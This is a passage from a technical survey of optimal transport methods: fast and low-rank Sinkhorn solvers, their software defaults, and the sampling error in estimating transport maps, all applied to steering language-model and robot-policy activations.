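Ye and colleagues focused on a single GPU. They noticed that with squared Euclidean costs, a Sinkhorn update has the same form as the normalisation in the attention layers of language models, for which engineers have written fast code. Their solver, FlashSinkhorn, uses the same techniques. It was 9 to 32 times faster than KeOps, an established library that also avoids storing the matrix, in their main comparison of the basic solve, and up to about 5 times faster than Google's OTT-JAX. In a test on image features with 512 coordinates,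 it handled 60,000 points in less than a gigabyte of memory, while the version that stores the matrix could not handle more than 20,000.

Most of these timings cover ten iterations in a reduced-precision number format. In full single precision, an iteration on 10,000 points took 3.8 milliseconds, and the complete solve took between 7.6 and 19 seconds depending on ε. Scaling up Kamenetsky's timings suggests that an exact solution would take about 22 seconds on two ordinary processor cores, though his timings are for points in a plane. The speed advantage shrinks as the vectors get longer. At 1,024 coordinates, the longest vectors tested, FlashSinkhorn ran at only 50 to 70% of the speed of the solver that stores the matrix, for 5,000 to 20,000 points. Activation vectors are often several times longer, so for steering the main benefit of such a solver is likely to be lower memory use when keeping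 an activation for every token produces 30,000 points or more.

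## Low-rank transport plans and when they save work

Another way to shrink a large transport problem is to restrict the plan itself. In a low-rank plan, no mass goes straight from a source point to a target point. It goes first to one of r intermediate groups, and each group then shares out its mass among the target points. Write $Q_{ik}$ for the mass that source point i sends to group k, $R_{jk}$ for the mass that group k sends to target point j, and $g_k$ for the total passing through group k. Mass from different sources mixes completely inside a group, so target j gets the same fraction, $R_{jk}/g_k$, of whatever each source puts in. Adding up over the groups gives

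$$P_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{r}\frac{Q_{ik}R_{jk}}{g_k},\qquad\text{or}\qquad P=Q\,\mathrm{diag}(1/g)\,R^{\top}.$$

Q has n rows and R has m rows, but both have only r columns. The smallest r that works for a given plan is its nonnegative rank, or rank for short.

With r = 1, all the mass mixes in a single group, which gives the independent plan. Its barycentric projection sends every activation to the target mean. When r equals the smaller of n and m, the factorization can represent any plan, including the exact one. For equal-sized sets, each matched pair gets its own group.

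Two copies of the four-point example, placed 20 units apart, illustrate what happens in between. The sources are at 0, 1, 20 and 21 and the targets at 2, 4, 22 and 24, each with weight 1/4.

| Groups r | Lowest cost | Destinations of 0, 1, 20 and 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 207.5 | 13, 13, 13, 13 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 3, 3, 23, 23 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 2, 4, 23, 23 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 2, 4, 22, 24 |

Using two groups removes almost all the excess cost because the data has two clusters, but it sends both members of each cluster to the same place. These rank-2 destinations are each one unit from the exact ones. The difference in means sends the four points to 2.5, 3.5, 22.5 and 23.5, which are each only half a unit off. As with blurring, a plan with a cost close to the optimum can still give a poor map.

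The same limit applies in any number of dimensions. Each group has a centre, which is the weighted average of the targets it supplies. Barycentric projection sends every source activation to a weighted average of these r centres. With 50 groups, all the destinations lie in a flat subspace of at most 49 dimensions, even if the activations have 4,000 coordinates.

### The algorithm

Scetbon, Cuturi and Peyré (2021), in *Low-Rank Sinkhorn Factorization*, search for Q, R and g directly. They minimise the total cost

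$$\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\sum_k\frac{Q_{ik}R_{jk}}{g_k}$$

over non-negative tables whose sums agree. Every row of Q must sum to 1/n and every row of R to 1/m, and column k of both tables must sum to $g_k$. They also keep every $g_k$ above a small floor α, since the formula divides by it.

This problem is not convex, unlike the exact and entropic ones. The unknowns multiply each other in the cost, and the average of two rank-r plans can have a rank as high as 2r. It is also NP-hard, as Schmidt, Halmos and Raphael (2026), in *Transport Clustering*, point out, so nobody expects a fast method that always finds the best solution. The algorithm of Scetbon and colleagues looks for a good local solution by mirror descent, a form of gradient descent that multiplies the unknowns by positive factors and so keeps them positive. Without an entropy term, one step with step size γ works as follows:

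1. Compute $CR\,\mathrm{diag}(1/g)$. Its entry (i, k) is the average cost of moving source i to the targets of group k. Multiply $Q_{ik}$ by $e^{-\gamma\,\cdot\,\text{that cost}}$, which shifts the mass of each source toward the groups that serve it cheaply.
2. Do the same for R with $C^{\top}Q\,\mathrm{diag}(1/g)$, the average cost of reaching each target from the sources of group k.
3. Multiply $g_k$ by $e^{\gamma\omega_k/g_k^2}$, where $\omega_k$ is the k-th diagonal entry of $Q^{\top}CR$.
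4. Replace the three results with the nearest Q, R and g that satisfy all the constraints, measuring nearness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

In the example with two groups, suppose that group 1 sends 60% of its mass to the targets at 2 and 4 and 40% to those at 22 and 24, and that group 2 does the reverse. The mean squared distance from the source at 0 to the targets is then 218 through group 1 and 322 through group 2. With γ = 0.01, step 1 multiplies the ratio of the source's mass in group 1 to its mass in group 2 by $e^{1.04}$, or about 2.8.

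Step 4 needs an inner loop, Dykstra's algorithm, which alternates between two corrections. The first rescales the rows of Q and R to the required sums and raises any $g_k$ below α to α. The second sets each $g_k$ to the cube root of the product of its current value and the two column sums, then rescales column k of Q and R to sum to the new $g_k$. This resembles the Sinkhorn algorithm, except that the loop carries its earlier corrections forward so that it ends at the nearest valid point rather than just any valid one.

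Scetbon and colleagues prove that the method approaches a stationary point, where small changes no longer lower the cost to first order. The theorem requires a tiny step size, about 10⁻¹⁶ divided by the norm of C at the lower bound they used in their experiments (α = 10⁻⁵), so in practice users choose larger steps by other rules. In *Low-rank Optimal Transport*, Scetbon and Cuturi (2022) recommend setting each step size to a constant between 1 and 10 divided by the square of the largest entry in the current gradient.

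The starting point matters because the problem is not convex. The solver never leaves the most obvious start, in which every source and every target spreads its mass over the groups in proportion to g. Every group then sends mass to the same mixture of targets, so in the example the cost from the source at 0 is 270 through either group, and shifting its mass between them doesn't lower the cost. Scetbon and colleagues begin with a rank-2 blend instead. Scetbon and Cuturi prefer to run k-means on one of the two sets and tie both sets to the resulting centres. They compared four starts on texts from the 20 Newsgroups collection, with about 250 points per problem and 50 repetitions. Given enough steps, all the starts reached the same cost. But the random and rank-2 starts sometimes lay near poor stationary points, where progress was so slow that the stopping rule ended the run too early.

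### Factoring the cost matrix

Steps 1 and 2 multiply the cost matrix by a table with r columns, which takes nmr multiplications each. The squared Euclidean cost offers a shortcut, because it expands into two squared lengths and a dot product. Let row i of a matrix A be $(\|x_i\|^2,\,1,\,-2x_i)$ and row j of a matrix B be $(1,\,\|y_j\|^2,\,y_j)$. Each row has d + 2 entries, where d is the number of coordinates, and $C=AB^{\top}$ exactly. The program never has to form C. It computes $B^{\top}R$ with m(d + 2)r multiplications and multiplies the small result by A with another n(d + 2)r. One step therefore takes

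$$2(n+m)(d+2)\,r$$

multiplications, plus (n + m)r for each round of the inner loop, up to a constant. The work grows in proportion to the number of points and not to its square, which is why Scetbon and colleagues describe the method as linear-time.

For activations, the factor d + 2 removes much of this advantage. With n points on each side, the factored product takes fewer multiplications than the stored matrix C only when n exceeds 2(d + 2), which is 8,004 for activations with 4,000 coordinates. With 3,500 points per side, the factored product takes 2.3 times as many multiplications as using C directly.

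A low-rank step compares even less favorably with a round of the ordinary Sinkhorn algorithm, which takes 2nm multiplications on a stored matrix. The low-rank step takes fewer only when n exceeds 2(d + 2)r. With 50 groups, that threshold is 400 points in two dimensions and about 400,000 in 4,000 dimensions. The main timing tests of Scetbon and colleagues used 5,000 and 10,000 points in two dimensions, and the low-rank method came close to the exact cost sooner than Sinkhorn with a small ε. They report similar results in higher dimensions, but the Sinkhorn version in these tests did not use logarithms and failed to converge at the smallest ε.

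The low-rank method looks better when the cost matrix no longer fits in memory. A Sinkhorn solver that recomputes the costs block by block needs about 2nmd multiplications per round, so the work per step grows with the dimension d in both methods, and a low-rank step takes less work once n exceeds roughly 2r. The total time also depends on how many steps each method takes, and no theorem gives a useful estimate of either number.

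### Storage, and why full rank saves nothing

The full plan has nm entries, while Q and R together have (n + m)r. For 3,500 source and 3,500 target activations at eight bytes per number, that gives:

| Stored object | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full plan | 12.25 million | 98 MB |
| Factors of rank 50 | 350,000 | 2.8 MB |
| Factors of rank 1,750 | 12.25 million | 98 MB |
| Factors of rank 3,500 | 24.5 million | 196 MB |

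The factors save memory only while r is below half the sample size, and at full rank they take twice the space of the plan they replace. Computation increases even more. With 4,000 coordinates, a full-rank step needs about 196 billion multiplications, about 8,000 times as many as a Sinkhorn round on the stored matrix. Because the problem is not convex, the result may still miss the exact plan, which an ordinary matching routine would find in about a second at this size if Kamenetsky's timings carry over. The exact plan also takes the least space, because a one-to-one matching can be stored as a list of 3,500 partners.

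Even the 98 megabytes for the full plan fit easily in a modern computer's memory, so saving memory is a poor reason to choose a low rank at this size. It becomes a good reason at 100,000 points per side, where the full plan would take 80 gigabytes and rank-50 factors 80 megabytes, although A and B need 6.4 gigabytes if the activations have 4,000 coordinates. OTT-JAX's *Low-rank Sinkhorn* tutorial solves a problem with about 100,000 points per side in seven dimensions at ranks from 15 to 100. The transport cost falls as the rank rises, though the tutorial warns that it may occasionally increase slightly because the solver may stop at different local solutions.

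### Defaults in the software

According to its documentation, POT's *ot.lowrank* module defaults to full rank, which is the smaller of the two sample sizes. Khayatan and colleagues list the same setting for their robot policies. OTT-JAX's *ott.solvers.linear.sinkhorn_lr.LRSinkhorn* has no default rank, so the user has to choose one.

POT's regularisation parameter, `reg`, also differs from the ε of the Sinkhorn algorithm, because it multiplies the sum of the entropies of Q, R and g, whereas ε multiplies the entropy of the plan P. Its default is 0, so only the rank limits how sharp the plan can be. With a positive value, both the rank and the entropies regularise the plan. As a result, in a test by Scetbon and colleagues, the ordinary Sinkhorn algorithm stayed close to the exact cost over a wider range of ε than the low-rank solver did.

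The units differ too. POT's documentation states that `rescale_cost` is off by default, but the function's signature turns it on. David and Vayer's *Low rank OT solvers*, the module's source file, divides A and B each by the square root of its own largest entry. For activations that aren't small, the largest entry is normally a squared length, so rescaling divides the costs by about the length of the longest source activation times that of the longest target activation. In the original four-point example the divisor is 4, so `reg` = 0.5 weighs as much against the cost as 2 would without rescaling. Moving all four points 100 units to the right leaves the transport problem unchanged but raises the divisor to 10,504, so the same `reg` weighs as much as 5,252. Subtracting a common mean from both sets beforehand avoids most of this. The reported transport cost is also in rescaled units, so it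 is not a squared Wasserstein distance until the user multiplies it by the divisor.

The outer loop always runs for 100 steps, without testing whether the cost has settled. `numItermax` limits only the inner loop, so raising it gives more accurate projections but no further descent. The option that takes its step size from the convergence theorem is unusable with the default floor of 10⁻¹⁰, because the step is so small that rounding removes it.

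POT's default start is random. Its k-means option, which differs from the one Scetbon and Cuturi propose, clusters the sources and targets separately, so group 1 of the sources may not lie near group 1 of the targets. In the eight-point example, it could begin by pairing the low sources with the high targets, at a cost of 407.5, about twice that of the independent plan. With this function, it is worth trying several starts and comparing the costs.

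### Rank as a regulariser

A low-rank plan can be worthwhile even when memory is plentiful. An exact plan pairs each recorded activation with one target, and much of that pairing depends on which activations were sampled. The centre of a group in a low-rank plan is an average over many activations, so it is less sensitive to any one of them. Scetbon and Cuturi also prove a bound on the sampling error of the low-rank cost, and the dimension does not appear explicitly in that bound.

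The rank is easier to set than ε in one respect, as Scetbon and colleagues note. It is a whole number between 1 and the sample size, and it does not depend on the scale of the activations. But a small rank gives no general assurance of a cost near the optimum. Scetbon and Cuturi bound the gap between the rank-r cost and the exact cost by

$$C_{\max}\,\log\frac{\min(n,m)}{r-1}.$$

For 3,500 points per side and r = 50, this bound is 4.3 times the largest cost, so it rules nothing out, because the gap can never exceed the largest cost. The bound first drops below the largest cost at r = 1,289. The paper's other bounds use the geometry of the space and weaken in high dimensions. When an optimal map exists, the bound for squared Euclidean cost shrinks like $r^{-2/d}$, so with d = 4,000 coordinates, raising r from 1 to 50 lowers it by 0.2%.

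These are worst cases, and low-rank plans may do far better on activations that fall into clusters, as they did on the eight points. Without clusters, the exact plan has no low-rank structure. Schmidt and colleagues observe that a one-to-one matching, written as a table of zeros and ones, has n equal singular values. The best rank-50 approximation of a matching of 3,500 pairs therefore captures only 1.4% of its squared Frobenius norm. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) includes a deliberately unfavourable example on a line, where the plan at small ε lies close to the graph of a function and low-rank plans approach it only gradually as r grows. A researcher can test for low-rank structure by solving at several ranks and checking where the cost levels off.

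### Rank as a clustering method

The intermediate groups are also a result in their own right, because they divide both sets into clusters and match them at the same time. With the squared Euclidean cost, the total cost of a low-rank plan splits into

$$\sum_k g_k\Big(V^{x}_k+V^{y}_k+\|\bar x_k-\bar y_k\|^2\Big),$$

where $V^x_k$ and $V^y_k$ are the average squared distances of the group's source and target activations from their own means, $\bar x_k$ and $\bar y_k$. Schmidt and colleagues give this formula for groups that do not share points, and it holds for soft groups too. In the example with two groups, the terms are 0.25, 1 and 6.25, which add up to 7.5. A good low-rank plan thus needs tight source clusters, tight target clusters and a short distance between each matched pair. Running k-means on the two sets separately takes account of only the first two.

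If the source and target sets are identical, the last term can be zero, and the lowest cost is twice the k-means objective. Scetbon and Cuturi prove this link, and the hardness result of Schmidt and colleagues follows from it. The low-rank cost from a set to itself is therefore not zero. Scetbon and Cuturi correct this the same way the Sinkhorn divergence corrects the entropic cost. When they moved 1,000 random points toward a crescent-shaped target by lowering the uncorrected rank-100 cost, the points settled into a distorted shape. Lowering the corrected cost recovered the crescent.

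### Newer solvers

One group on the source side must match exactly one group on the target side in the 2021 factorisation. This is awkward if the sources form ten clusters and the targets five. Halmos, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Rank Optimal Transport through Factor Relaxation with Latent Coupling*, put a small transport plan T between the two sets of groups:

$$P=Q\,\mathrm{diag}(1/g_Q)\,T\,\mathrm{diag}(1/g_R)\,R^{\top}.$$

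Q and R no longer have to share their column sums, so each step reduces to three smaller transport problems that Sinkhorn-type iterations can solve without Dykstra's algorithm. In a test with five clusters on one side and ten on the other, the new solver found the clusters and the links between them. The 2021 solver, run with five groups, placed group centres in the empty space between clusters. The latent plan T has the same role as the plans between clusters in the steering method of Abdullaev and colleagues, which forms the clusters first and then transports them.

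Halmos and colleagues compared their solver with the 2021 solver on 1,000 points per side in two dimensions, with ranks from 20 to 200, and on 5,000 points per side in two and ten dimensions. Theirs reached a lower transport cost at every rank and from every starting point. With 1,000 points and rank 100, it took half the processor time, even though they counted set-up time only for their own solver. They also aligned about 30,000 cells from one mouse embryo with about 50,000 from a later stage, a problem whose full plan would have 1.5 billion entries. They considered a full-rank solution infeasible, but newer Sinkhorn solvers that never store the matrix, such as FlashSinkhorn, now handle problems of about this size. The choice of rank and the sensitivity to the starting point remain open problems, and the method adds another parameter to tune.

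The same group's hierarchical refinement (2025) uses low-rank steps to recover a one-to-one matching without storing a large table. It solves a low-rank problem, splits both sets into the matched groups, and repeats the procedure inside each group until every group contains one source and one target. On the eight points, the first split separates {0, 1} and {2, 4} from {20, 21} and {22, 24}, and a second split inside each half gives the exact matching. If every split halves the groups, 100,000 points need about 17 levels, and memory grows only in proportion to the number of points. However, an early mistake is permanent because later steps never compare points in different groups, and the low-rank solver is not guaranteed to find a good split.

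Transport clustering, a 2026 method by Schmidt and colleagues, first finds the exact one-to-one matching, then reorders the targets so that each source sits beside its partner, and finally clusters the pairs with a generalised form of k-means. This replaces the search over Q, R and g with a single clustering problem. Let γ now stand for the exact cost divided by the best rank-r cost. If the clustering step is solved optimally, the resulting plan has a cost at most $1+\gamma+\sqrt{2\gamma}$ times the best rank-r cost for kernel costs, a class that includes the squared Euclidean cost. Since γ is at most 1, this factor never exceeds 3.42. Earlier low-rank solvers guarantee only a stationary point. Schmidt and colleagues report lower costs than those solvers on synthetic data and on large, high-dimensional datasets.

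Such a method still requires finding the exact plan. According to *Low-Rank Tensor Representations for Efficient Multimarginal Optimal Transport* (2026), it also requires source and target sets of equal size. For a few thousand activations per side, neither requirement is hard to meet, since exact matching takes seconds and a researcher can usually record equal numbers.

Other 2026 work stays closer to the original algorithm. *Cluster-Aware Matching via Laplacian Optimal Transport* (2026) applies the 2021 scheme to a cost that favors plans consistent with the clusters. *A Riemannian Approach to Low-Rank Optimal Transport* (2026) notes that existing low-rank solvers are first-order methods, which use the slope of the cost but not its curvature.

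## What can be estimated from a few thousand samples

All these solvers find a plan between recorded activations, and recordings from other sentences would have given a different plan. An edit has to work on activations from new text, so the goal is to estimate transport between the two distributions the recordings were sampled from. Sampling error affects estimates of the distance between these distributions, the plan that pairs their activations, and the map that gives a new activation its destination.

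### Two samples from the same distribution

When 2,000 source points and 2,000 target points are drawn independently from the same standard Gaussian in 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma2-2B's activations, the true transport cost is zero and the optimal map leaves every point in place.

The squared distance between a source point and a target point is a sum of 2,304 squared differences. Each difference has variance 2, so the sum averages 4,608, with a standard deviation of √(8 × 2,304) ≈ 136. The smallest of the four million entries in the cost matrix is usually above 3,900, and no transport plan can cost less than that entry.

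Expanding the squared distance into $\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2-2\,x\cdot y$ gives a tighter bound. A one-to-one matching uses every point once, so the squared lengths contribute about 4,608 to the average cost under any matching, and only the dot products depend on which points are paired. For one source point, $2\,x\cdot y$ varies over the targets with a standard deviation of about 96. The largest of 2,000 such values is on average 3.4 standard deviations above zero, or about 330. Even if every source point could be paired with its best target, the average cost would be about 4,280. Random pairing costs 4,608, so the optimal matching lowers the average cost by at most about 7%.

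The estimated distance is therefore at least 65 when the true distance is zero. The plan is close to arbitrary, because thousands of very different matchings have nearly the same transport cost. Using it as a map is worse than leaving the points in place, since it moves a typical point by 65 units when the point is only 48 units from the mean. Shifting every point by the difference in means gives a much smaller error. The squared length of that difference here is about 2 × 2,304/2,000 = 2.3, so each point moves by about 1.5 units.

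More data would not fix the matching. To halve the matching cost, a typical source point would need a partner whose dot product with it lies 24 standard deviations above zero, and finding one would take more than 10¹²⁶ samples.

The cost is the sum of the squared distance between the means and a term for the shapes, and the example also shows that sampling error can make the shape term large. For these samples, the first part is 2.3 and the second is at least 4,275, although the underlying distributions have the same shape. Using the shape term to decide whether a mean shift is enough therefore requires first finding out how large sampling error alone would make it.

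### Known rates

*Statistical optimal transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) collects most of what statisticians have proved about such errors. The table below shows how the errors shrink with the sample size n for bounded distributions in more than four dimensions, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The last column gives the factor by which the sample must grow to halve the error in 20 dimensions.

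| Quantity | Further assumptions | Error | Factor at d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W₂ from a sample to its own distribution | none | $n^{-1/d}$ | 1,048,576 |
| W₂ between two distributions | they are a fixed distance apart | $n^{-2/d}$ | 1,024 |
| Map (squared error) | Lipschitz map | $n^{-2/d}$ | 1,024 |
| Map (squared error) | s bounded derivatives | $n^{-2s/(2s-2+d)}$ | 45 for s = 2 |
| Map (squared error) | family with a fixed number of parameters | $1/n$ | 2 |
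| Entropic cost | fixed ε | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 |
| Entropic map (squared error) | fixed ε | $1/n$ | 2 |
| Low-rank cost | fixed rank r | $\sqrt{r/n}$ | 4 |

The rate in the first row has a geometric cause. If a d-dimensional unit cube is divided into 2n equal smaller cubes, a sample of n points leaves at least half of them empty. The empty cubes hold at least half the mass of a uniform distribution, and that mass has to travel a distance comparable to the side of a small cube, $(2n)^{-1/d}$. In one dimension this side shrinks quickly as n grows, but with 2,000 points in 2,304 dimensions it is still 99.6% of the side of the whole cube.

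Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. Fournier and Guillin (2015) proved upper bounds of this kind for Wasserstein distances of every order, without requiring bounded distributions. Chewi and colleagues prove that every estimator of the distribution has an error of this order for some distribution on the cube, so a better method does not help in general. Rodríguez and colleagues cite the curse as a reason to fit a separate map for each coordinate.

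Repeating the calculation on fresh samples would not reveal the error in the Gaussian example, because every repetition would give almost the same wrong answer. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) shows that the sample distance stays very close to its expected value.

The curse of dimensionality weakens when one of the two distributions is simple. According to Chewi and colleagues, how fast the estimated distance between them converges as the sample grows depends on the smaller of their intrinsic dimensions. If one distribution consists of a fixed, finite set of points, the rate does not depend on dimension. Replacing the target activations with a few cluster centres therefore makes estimation easier, but it gives the distance to the centres, which may differ greatly from the distance to the target distribution.

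### Maps for new activations

An exact plan gives destinations only to recorded source activations. The simplest way to extend it is to send each new activation to the destination of its nearest recorded neighbour. Chewi and colleagues report that no other method has a better worst-case rate unless one assumes more smoothness. Deb, Ghosal and Sen (2021) proved that if the true map is Lipschitz (it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor), barycentric projections of the exact plan have a squared error of order $n^{-2/d}$ at the recorded source points.

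Smoothness helps because activations far apart then carry information about each other's destinations. Hütter and Rigollet (2019), in *Minimax estimation of smooth optimal transport maps*, found the best possible rate for maps with s bounded derivatives (the fourth row of the table). The optimal map is the gradient of a convex function, so their estimator searches a class of smooth convex functions for the one that best solves the dual transport problem on the samples, and uses its gradient as the estimated map.

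For activations with d = 2,304 and a map with two bounded derivatives, the squared error falls at a rate of $n^{-4/2306}$, so doubling the sample lowers it by about 0.1%. The map would need 1,151 bounded derivatives to reach a rate of $n^{-1/2}$.

Restricting the map to a family with a fixed number of parameters removes d from the exponent. Chewi and colleagues prove a squared error bound of order (log n)/n for such families if the true map belongs to the family and neither stretches nor compresses space too much, and if the source distribution is not split into separate pieces. The constant in this bound depends on the number of parameters. A shift has 2,304 parameters, while the optimal affine map between two Gaussians in this space has about 2.7 million, because it requires estimating covariance matrices.

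An accurate map also produces an accurate edited distribution. If $\hat T$ is the estimated map, T the true one and $\hat\nu$ the distribution that $\hat T$ produces, then

$$W_2^2(\hat\nu,\nu)\le\int\|\hat T(x)-T(x)\|^2\,d\mu(x).$$

A good match between the edited activations and the target set is weak evidence that the map is right. In the Gaussian example, the nearest-neighbour rule sends new activations to recorded targets, so the edited set looks much like a sample of the target distribution, even though the rule moves almost every activation a long way unnecessarily.

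### Why a fixed ε does not remove the difficulty

The last three rows of the table seem to offer a way out, since their rates do not depend on the dimension. For the entropic problem, the difficulty moves into the constants. Genevay, Chizat and colleagues (2019) proved the first bounds, with a constant of the form $e^{O(1/\varepsilon)}\varepsilon^{-O(d)}$. Mena and Niles-Weed (2019) removed the exponential factor, which leaves a power of 1/ε that grows with the dimension. One version of the bound in the textbook is proportional to

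$$\frac{1+\varepsilon^{-d/2}}{\sqrt n}.$$

Chewi and colleagues also prove bounds that do not depend on d, but their constants grow exponentially in 1/ε. For distributions inside a ball of diameter 1, where no cost exceeds 1, their bound on the squared error of the entropic map contains a term of order $\varepsilon^2e^{14/\varepsilon}/n$. With ε = 1 and 2,000 samples, this term is about 600, although the error can never exceed 1. With ε = 0.1, the factor multiplying 1/n is above 10⁵⁸. These are upper bounds, and the actual errors may be far smaller, but the theory does not guarantee this at realistic sample sizes.

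The other difficulty is that these rates measure how well one recovers the blurred map, and the blurred map may be far from the true one. In the Gaussian example, the earlier formula from Pooladian and colleagues shows how far the blurred map pulls each point towards the mean, where the right map keeps 100% of the distance:

| ε | Share of the distance from the mean that the true entropic map keeps |
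|---|---|
| 0.42 | 90% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 96 | 2% |
| 4,608 (the typical cost) | 0.04% |

At ε = 0.42 the blurred map would be acceptable, but a plan computed from the samples would be nearly the exact matching, because the costs of a point's possible partners typically differ by far more than 0.42. At ε = 4,608 the plan is easy to estimate, but it sends every activation almost exactly to the target mean, which gives a squared error of about 2,300. No value in between gives both an acceptable map and a plan that is easy to estimate. At ε = 10, for example, the map has lost most of the spread, and the sample plan still depends heavily on each point's few best partners.

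One can let ε shrink as the sample grows, so that the blurred map approaches the true one. Pooladian and Niles-Weed (2021) analysed this estimator, which is quick to compute. Chewi and colleagues note that its convergence rate is not the best possible in general, but is when one distribution is a finite set of points.

Low-rank costs have the same weakness, because even a precise estimate of one can be far from the true cost. Scetbon and Cuturi's sampling bound, of order √(r/n) times the largest cost for rank r and n samples, looks favourable for a rank of 50 and 2,000 samples, but it only limits the error in estimating the low-rank cost. The true cost from the 2,304-dimensional Gaussian to itself is zero, while the lowest rank-50 cost is twice the Gaussian's k-means objective, or at least 4,592. Random pairing gives 4,608.

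Adding Gaussian noise to both distributions before comparing them also gives a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. *Statistical optimal transport* shows that the constant in this rate necessarily grows exponentially with the dimension. *Limit Distribution Theory for the Smooth 1-Wasserstein Distance with Applications* (2021) examines how the intrinsic dimension affects the estimate through the amount of smoothing.

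### Effective and intrinsic dimension

Real activations do not fill their space evenly, which makes them easier to handle than the standard Gaussian. Suppose the k-th direction has variance $\lambda_k$. The argument from dot products then shows that the optimal matching of 2,000 points costs at least a share

$$1-\frac{3.4}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{eff}}}},\qquad d_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_k\lambda_k\big)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2},$$

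of what random pairing costs. The number $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is a common measure of effective dimension. It equals the number of coordinates when all variances are equal and approaches 1 when one direction dominates. For 2,304 coordinates it gives:

| Variance of direction k | Effective dimension | Lower bound on the cost, as a share of random pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,304 | 93% |
| 1/k | 42 | 47% |
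| 1/k² | 2.5 | 6% |

The formula gives a negative number in the last row, so the 6% is instead a bound from rate–distortion theory on how well any 2,000 points can represent a distribution. A fast-decaying spectrum clearly lowers the error, but an effective dimension of 2.5 does not mean that the problem behaves like one in two or three dimensions. Halving the 6% bound would take about 27 million samples, because weaker directions come to dominate the remaining error as n grows. Those directions may also be the ones that matter for the edit, since politeness or movement speed need not lie along a direction of high variance.

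Intrinsic dimension is a related idea that also applies to curved sets. If the number of balls of diameter δ needed to cover the activations grows like $\delta^{-s}$ as δ shrinks, the set has dimension s, however many coordinates each vector has. Weed and Bach prove that s then replaces d in the rate at which a sample's distance to its own distribution shrinks. They use a version of this count that may ignore a small part of the mass. Their theorem assumes a bounded space and, for W₂, applies to dimensions above 4.

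They also show that the rate can change with the sample size. Suppose the activations form ten tight clusters. A few hundred samples are enough to find the clusters and their weights, so the error falls quickly at first. Once the error is about the width of a cluster, reducing it further requires estimating the shape inside each cluster, and it falls at the slower high-dimensional rate. A transport plan between cluster centres needs only the centres and weights, which a few hundred samples are enough to estimate.

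A researcher can estimate the intrinsic dimension from the transport distances themselves. Block, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Using Wasserstein Distances*, use W₁, which charges the distance itself instead of its square. They compute it between two independent samples of size n, repeat this with two larger samples, and convert the decrease into a dimension. If the larger samples are twice the size, the estimate is

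$$\hat d=\frac{\log 2}{\log W_1(n)-\log W_1(2n)}.$$

For example, a distance that falls by 5% when the sample doubles gives a dimension of about 13.5.

Intrinsic dimension can be estimated from how fast the transport distance falls as the sample grows. This requires samples large enough for the distance to follow its eventual rate, and the required number grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension. Block and colleagues tested the method on images of the handwritten digit 7, with sample sizes from 32 to 2,048. The transport distance should fall along a straight line on logarithmic axes. It did not when they used Euclidean distances between images, so no single dimension described the data at those sizes. The line was much straighter when they measured distances along a graph that connects neighbouring images. Steering methods use the Euclidean cost, so the Euclidean result is the relevant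 one for them.

Activations are also likely to have small noise in all directions. With enough samples, any consistent estimator of dimension will then return the full number of coordinates, so a measured dimension describes the activations only at the sample size used. The dimension may also differ between layers, models and kinds of text, so measuring it on the layer to be edited is better than using a figure from elsewhere.

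### Tokens from one text and successive robot movements

The theorems above assume independent samples. Rodríguez and colleagues treat their activations as independent, which is reasonable because they average over tokens and keep one vector per sentence. The assumption is much less reasonable when a researcher keeps every token, because tokens from the same text share a topic, an author and much of their context, so their activations resemble each other.

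A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this can matter. If a set has N tokens from texts of m tokens each, and any two tokens of a text have correlation ρ, then the mean is only as accurate as one from

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent tokens. For 500 sentences of 40 tokens and ρ = 0.2, the 20,000 activations are worth about 2,270. For ρ = 0.5 they are worth fewer than 1,000.

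Robot recordings are likely to be worse, because a camera image changes little from one moment to the next. If each activation has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before, and the correlation decays geometrically with time, 20,000 successive time steps give a mean as accurate as about 510 independent ones. These formulas apply only to means, and there is no equally simple one for transport plans. But the gaps between recorded activations are the main source of error in the transport distance, and near-copies do little to fill them.

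Dependence between samples also makes test results look too good when a researcher splits the tokens at random. Both halves then contain tokens from the same sentences, and many activations have a near-copy in the other half. This makes the transport cost between the halves much lower than between tokens of different texts. Splits should keep each text, or each run of a robot, in one half.

### When the sets differ in more than the wanted property

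Collecting more samples does not correct bias in how they were chosen. Transport matches the whole target distribution, so it moves activations along every difference between the source and target sets, including differences the researcher did not intend to change.

Suppose 70% of the rude sentences are about sport and 30% about cooking, while the polite sentences have the opposite proportions. Suppose also that politeness shifts an activation by 1 unit and that the two topics lie 10 units apart in an orthogonal direction. To match the polite proportions, 40% of the rude sentences have to move from sport to cooking, which is four in seven of the sport activations. With squared distance as the cost, the optimal plan costs 1 for politeness plus 0.4 × 100 = 40 for topic, so nearly 98% of the cost comes from the unwanted difference in topic.

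The difference in means is also confounded, shifting every activation 1 unit towards politeness and 4 units towards cooking. Transport has the same average displacement, as Makarov's result requires, but concentrates the change of topic on some activations, which it moves all the way to cooking. Either error can do more damage, depending on the network.

Small sets will differ by chance even if the researcher samples them fairly. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) fit their maps to 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences from Jigsaw, a collection of online comments. If a fifth of all comments concern politics, each set will contain about 6 such comments, and the two counts will typically differ by about 3, or 10 percentage points. The researchers train the maps of all layers jointly, with a loss that compares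 the two sets one coordinate at a time. This avoids the curse of dimensionality but does not correct for confounding, such as a difference in topic between the sets.

In the robot data of Khayatan and colleagues, speed may correlate with the stage of the task, because a robot arm is likely to move slowly when it is about to grasp something and quickly when it crosses open space. A map from fast to slow activations could then also carry information about whether the arm is near an object.

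The best remedy is to collect sentences that differ only in the wanted property, for example by rewriting each rude sentence politely. Failing that, a researcher can weight the activations so that both sets have the same mix of topics, or solve a separate transport problem within each topic. Both alternatives require knowing the relevant topics, and solving separate problems leaves fewer samples for estimating each plan.

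### Checks before using a map

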